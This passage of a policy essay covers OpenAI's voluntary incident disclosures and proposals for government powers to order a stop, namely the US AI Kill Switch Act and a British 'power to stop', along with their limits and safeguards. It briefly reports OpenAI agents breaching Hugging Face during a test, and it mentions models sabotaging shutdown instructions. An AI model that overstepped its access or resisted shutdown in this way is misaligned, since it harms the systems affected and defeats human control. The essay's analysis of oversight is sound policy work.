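OpenAI has disclosed some other incidents voluntarily. In September, it confirmed an incident involving a German wiki and promised a disclosure framework. The EU code has no deadline for that kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can now propose an incident for publication and that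 the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements among staff. This process might have helped in May, when one team had seen the warning signs, but OpenAI still has the final say on what it discloses.

### Should governments be able to stop a model?

A developer might wait too long to withdraw its main model because it would lose revenue, anger customers and perhaps help its competitors. Some politicians therefore want governments to be able to order a stop.

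*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, but only if the event occurred outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so developers might not have to report a repeat of it, even though the bill's sponsors cite the attack as an example.

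In Britain, the House of Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth* proposed a "power to stop" in November.

The case for such powers is strongest when a danger is already public and the company refuses to act. They are less useful in a fast incident, because officials usually know less than the developer. The Secretary of Homeland Security could hardly have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents before 13 July, because OpenAI itself didn't yet know they were inside Hugging Face. Requiring developers to pause when they can't rule out a serious breach, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, would probably work faster.

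A government could also misuse the power to order a shutdown, for instance by threatening a company that had criticised it. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the government to publish its reasons, making each order expire after a few days, and letting the company challenge it in court. The court would have to review the order after it took effect, because a slow appeal beforehand would defeat its purpose.

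The switch also needs protection. If one official's instruction can shut down a model that thousands of hospitals use, an attacker who forges that instruction can shut it down too. Requiring several people to approve a full shutdown would make forgery harder, but the shutdown would take somewhat longer. Slowing the model down or blocking one dangerous feature could need fewer approvals, because a mistake would do less damage.

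A stop order can't withdraw stolen or published weights, and national borders limit it further. The British government could probably force a company to stop serving customers in Britain, but it would have much less control over a model running in the United States. British hospitals could therefore lose the model while people elsewhere continued to use it. If the danger were a cyberattack launched from abroad, the shutdown might disrupt British services without preventing the attack.

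A government that takes on the power to order a developer to stop or withdraw a model should practise using it. Officials could send a test order on a Sunday night, without warning, and time how long it takes to reach someone authorised to act on it. The developer wouldn't have to switch anything off during the test.
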